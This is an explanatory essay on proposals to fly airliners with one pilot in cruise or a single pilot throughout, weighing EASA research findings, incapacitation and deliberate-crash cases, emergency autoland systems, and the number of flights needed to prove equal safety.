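Two-person jets had been flying in the United States since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures. That year, American airlines made more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. This record is limited evidence that two-person crews were safe, because they flew only about 1.7 million of those flights, and that many flights without a fatal accident is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.8 fatal accidents per million. It also doesn't show whether two-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones, since neither had a fatal accident. Accident rates had fallen as two-person jets spread, but McLucas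 and colleagues were careful not to claim that one trend caused the other.

Accident rates kept falling after airliners stopped carrying flight engineers, so a smaller crew does not have to mean more accidents. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* presents that change as a model of caution, saying that early 737s carried a third crew member until testing proved that two were enough. But the pilots' union was still fighting two-person crews in 1981, more than a decade after the 737 entered service, so its opposition to smaller crews today is not strong evidence by itself.

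When the engineer left, though, two pilots remained, and each could still check the other's work and take over if the other fell ill. An airliner with one pilot would lose both safeguards.

### The two proposals

Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. The more modest proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations, would require only two. One would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, for up to two and a half hours at a time. European rules already allow pilots to nap in turns, but for no more than 45 minutes.

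The other proposal is to have a single pilot from take-off to landing. Automation could replace the second pilot, or someone on the ground could watch several flights and help when needed. *Single-pilot airline operations* (Harris, 2023) reported suggestions that single-pilot cargo flights might begin in the early 2030s and passenger flights later that decade.

### What the European researchers found

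The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) covers the proposal for one pilot in cruise.

Staying awake was a serious problem. In one experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot might doze off just after a visit, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

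The sleeping pilot is also of little help at first. Earlier research found that people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiment showed no effect on how crews handled an engine fire, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. In the other experiment, most pilots had difficulty following a rule to wait before helping, and some called it unrealistic. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave no time to recover from grogginess. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, during which the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

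Workload was comfortable in normal cruise but could become high after a complicated failure, with large differences between crews. One pilot, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose to divert to an unsuitable airport. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-check.

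They also doubted that a machine could yet recognise a sick pilot as well as a colleague can. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Cameras and eye trackers can detect drowsiness, but a colleague can also notice sweating or an illogical action and ask about it. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the longest period a pilot would spend alone under the proposals.

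Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than that the proposal is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned, and at least one of the experiments had few participants. But the gaps in the evidence are specific, and an airline that wants to fly this way should have to fill them.

### What the second pilot adds

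The joint NASA and FAA simulator study that included the airspeed failure also measured how hard pilots felt they were working. In runs with a resting pilot, that pilot wore a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the flight, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

According to Sarter and colleagues' summary of the results, captains and first officers both reported a lower workload in normal flight when one of them was resting than when they flew together, perhaps because coordinating with a colleague takes effort. During failures, workload was significantly higher for a pilot alone than for a full crew, while crews with a resting pilot were no busier than full crews. Faulhaber tested 14 pilots on approaches in an Airbus A320 simulator and likewise found that working alone was a problem mostly in abnormal situations.

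On workload alone, one pilot in cruise looks much easier to defend than one pilot throughout. But pilots who feel less busy do not necessarily miss less. Full crews were the most likely to notice the false airspeed before the alarm, and lone pilots were the least likely. The handover can also go wrong. In one run, the pilot flying did not say which checklist items were complete, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that the rest had been done.

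Eye-tracking research suggests that two pilots notice more than one because they watch different things. When a crew abandons a landing, the pilot flying mainly watches the aircraft's attitude, while the other checks speed, height, flaps and the autopilot's settings. A pilot alone has to monitor all of these.

Sarter and colleagues also point out that in half of the 14 rescues they studied, the crew had help from additional pilots who happened to be on board. This supports having more than one pilot, but it equally supports having three or four. Airlines stopped carrying flight engineers even though a third person would sometimes have helped. The decision should depend on how many accidents the second pilot prevents, which nobody has measured.

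### When the pilot collapses

Pilots can faint, have heart attacks or fall asleep, and computers can't. Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated depend on what counts as incapacitation. An Australian estimate of one incapacitation in 34,000 flights includes many cases of upset stomach. In the European survey, pilots reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation, apparently including severe tiredness, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours.

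So far, the usual safeguard against a pilot becoming incapacitated has been a second pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. There were 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. There were 32 on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. The aircraft and airlines differed, and cases in which a lone pilot recovered may not have been recorded, so the true difference is probably smaller, but these factors are unlikely to account for all of it.

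Emergency landing systems now offer another remedy, at least for small aircraft. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020. A passenger can turn it on with a button, or it can turn itself on if the pilot stops responding. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length, sends controllers updates, then lands and stops the aircraft.

It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system engaged and landed the aircraft near Denver. It announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator both pilots were conscious, had put on oxygen masks and chose to let it continue.

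One landing can't establish a success rate, and the pilots could have taken over. The larger limitation is that such a system lands an undamaged aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. Most of the celebrated rescues involved healthy pilots handling a damaged aircraft. A single-pilot airliner would be at risk if the pilot was incapacitated and the aircraft damaged at the same time, for example if an explosion damaged the controls and the loss of cabin pressure left the pilot unconscious.

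Engineers can at least test this kind of system directly. Suppose a lone pilot became completely incapacitated on one flight in a million. If the system failed in one such case in 100, it would add one fatal accident per 100 million flights. About 300 trials without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in fewer than one case in 100. False alarms need a much stricter limit. A system that wrongly took over on one flight in 10,000 would have 100 false alarms for every real emergency.

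### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during the cruise. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew the Airbus A320 into the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilot had a serious mental illness, which he had hidden from the airline.

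This is the best argument for taking control away from people, because no training or cockpit design would have helped. It is also an argument against leaving one pilot alone, since the co-pilot waited until the captain had gone, and flying with one pilot in cruise would create that opportunity on every flight. A colleague can sometimes intervene. In 1982, the captain of a Japan Air Lines DC-8 deliberately put engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo. The co-pilot and flight engineer struggled with him, and although the aircraft crashed short of the runway, 150 of the 174 people on board survived.

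An automatic override like the F-16's could steer an airliner away from a mountain, which would prevent some accidental crashes. But a pilot who wanted to crash would switch it off unless the designers made that impossible, and then nobody could stop it if a sensor failed. Pilots could disable the software on the 737 MAX, and its false commands still led to two crashes within two years of the aircraft entering service.

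The other possibility is to let someone on the ground take over. In NASA experiments described in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, ground operators with suitable displays could start helping a flight they had barely been following. However, an attacker could exploit a radio link that can overrule a pilot. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* warns of hacking, and Rutten and colleagues point to recent jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals. A malicious ground operator might also have access to several aircraft, whereas the Germanwings co-pilot had access to one.

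Such a system would have to be extraordinarily safe to be worth having for this purpose alone. Investigators attributed two airliner crashes between 2007 and 2016 to a pilot's deliberate act, the Germanwings crash and that of a Mozambican flight in 2013. The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 remains unexplained. There were 244 million departures in that decade, so the two crashes amount to about one per 120 million departures. An override that caused fatal accidents more often than that, through faults or attacks, would kill more people than it saved, assuming similar numbers on board.

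### Why one pilot may be harder to defend than none

A lone pilot might collapse during take-off or just before landing, when there is no time for anyone else to step in. Rutten and colleagues therefore conclude that a single-pilot airliner would need to be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unexpected happened.

A lone pilot would have the job that Bainbridge warned about, with no colleague to talk to or to catch a mistake. The airline would have to pay for nearly all the technology of a pilotless aircraft, while passengers would still be exposed to pilot error and, very rarely, to a deliberate crash. In return, there would be someone on board who could smell smoke or decide which instruments to believe. That may well be worth having, but if the machine is good enough to take over from the pilot at any moment, its makers should also have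 to show that the pilot makes the flight safer.

Removing the last pilot would end deliberate crashes by pilots. But every human decision would then depend on the ground link, and an airliner cannot pull over and wait, as a driverless taxi usually can. No airline has operated a pilotless passenger jet, so there is no record to judge it by.

### Decisions up to December 2026

EASA accepted that, with current cockpits, reduced-crew flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots. It is now focusing on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot flights, such as systems that reduce workload and detect drowsiness. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency had originally aimed for 2027. Airbus, which presented one-pilot cruise in 2022 as an ambition for long-haul flights, was expected to continue its research,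 according to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

The unions want the idea dropped. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) calls the shared expertise and judgement of two pilots "irreplaceable", which is as hard to support as Chialastri's claim that no computer can replace a pilot's judgement. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined the campaign in December 2026. In its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Sara Nelson, who leads an American flight attendants' union, calls the proposals "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Saving on crew is plainly part of the appeal, although Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

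Dubois reports in *NTSB Chair Warns Against Single-Pilot Operations* that Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB also opposes single-pilot airliners. She has said that technology should supplement safety, not supplant expertise and judgement. She is the official who objected to blaming drivers for 94 per cent of crashes.

The FAA has meanwhile become stricter about letting pilots fly some much smaller jets alone. Since 1984, it had allowed this for specially trained pilots in certain Cessna Citations that otherwise require two pilots. It ended these exemptions in September 2026 with its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026), citing falsified records, other widespread breaches of the conditions and an accident rate about twice that of similar Cessnas.

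That comparison does not show how much a second pilot improves safety, because the other Cessnas also had only one pilot, though they were designed or equipped for it. The FAA also divided accidents by the number of aircraft, so the difference may reflect one group flying more. A month later, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reported that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, supported exploring another route to approval.

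The FAA's reasoning in 1984 is more relevant to airliners. The agency granted the first exemption partly because no data specifically showed that flying these jets alone was less safe. Airline accidents are so rare that such data could be missing for decades even if flying with one pilot were more dangerous.

### How many flights would prove equal safety?

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that one-pilot airliners have fewer than one fatal accident in ten million flights. It would need about 30 million flights without a fatal accident, by the same rule used for simulated emergencies (n ≈ 3/p). A fatal accident during the trial would increase the number of flights needed.

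| Fatal accidents during the trial | Flights needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 5 | 105 million |

A fleet of 500 long-haul aircraft, each making two flights a day, would take about 82 years to complete 30 million flights. A fleet that exactly met the standard would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing those flights without a fatal accident, and would need to be about 13 times safer to have an 80 per cent chance.

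Waiting for proof of harm is no better. Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in ten million flights, and removing a pilot doubles the rate. Regulators would need about 90 million one-pilot flights to have a four in five chance of detecting the increase at the usual statistical standard. By then there would have been about 18 fatal accidents, nine of them because of the change.

If accident counts are the only evidence allowed, whichever side must supply the proof will therefore probably lose. Requiring proof from those who want to remove a pilot is reasonable, because the current arrangement works extremely well and a mistake could kill hundreds of people at a time. But applying the same rule strictly in 1981 would have kept the flight engineer in the cockpit.

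Regulators can learn faster by counting events that are more common than crashes, such as a monitoring system missing a drowsy pilot or one pilot correcting the other. Holbrook and colleagues consider any safety estimate for autonomous aircraft incomplete without data on what people contribute, and ordinary flights could supply some of it. EASA's plan to try the new technology with two pilots on board would let regulators collect such data at little risk. These trials would not show how a pilot behaves after two hours alone in the dark. To study that, researchers would need many more simulator flights at night, with pilots as tired as those on real flights.
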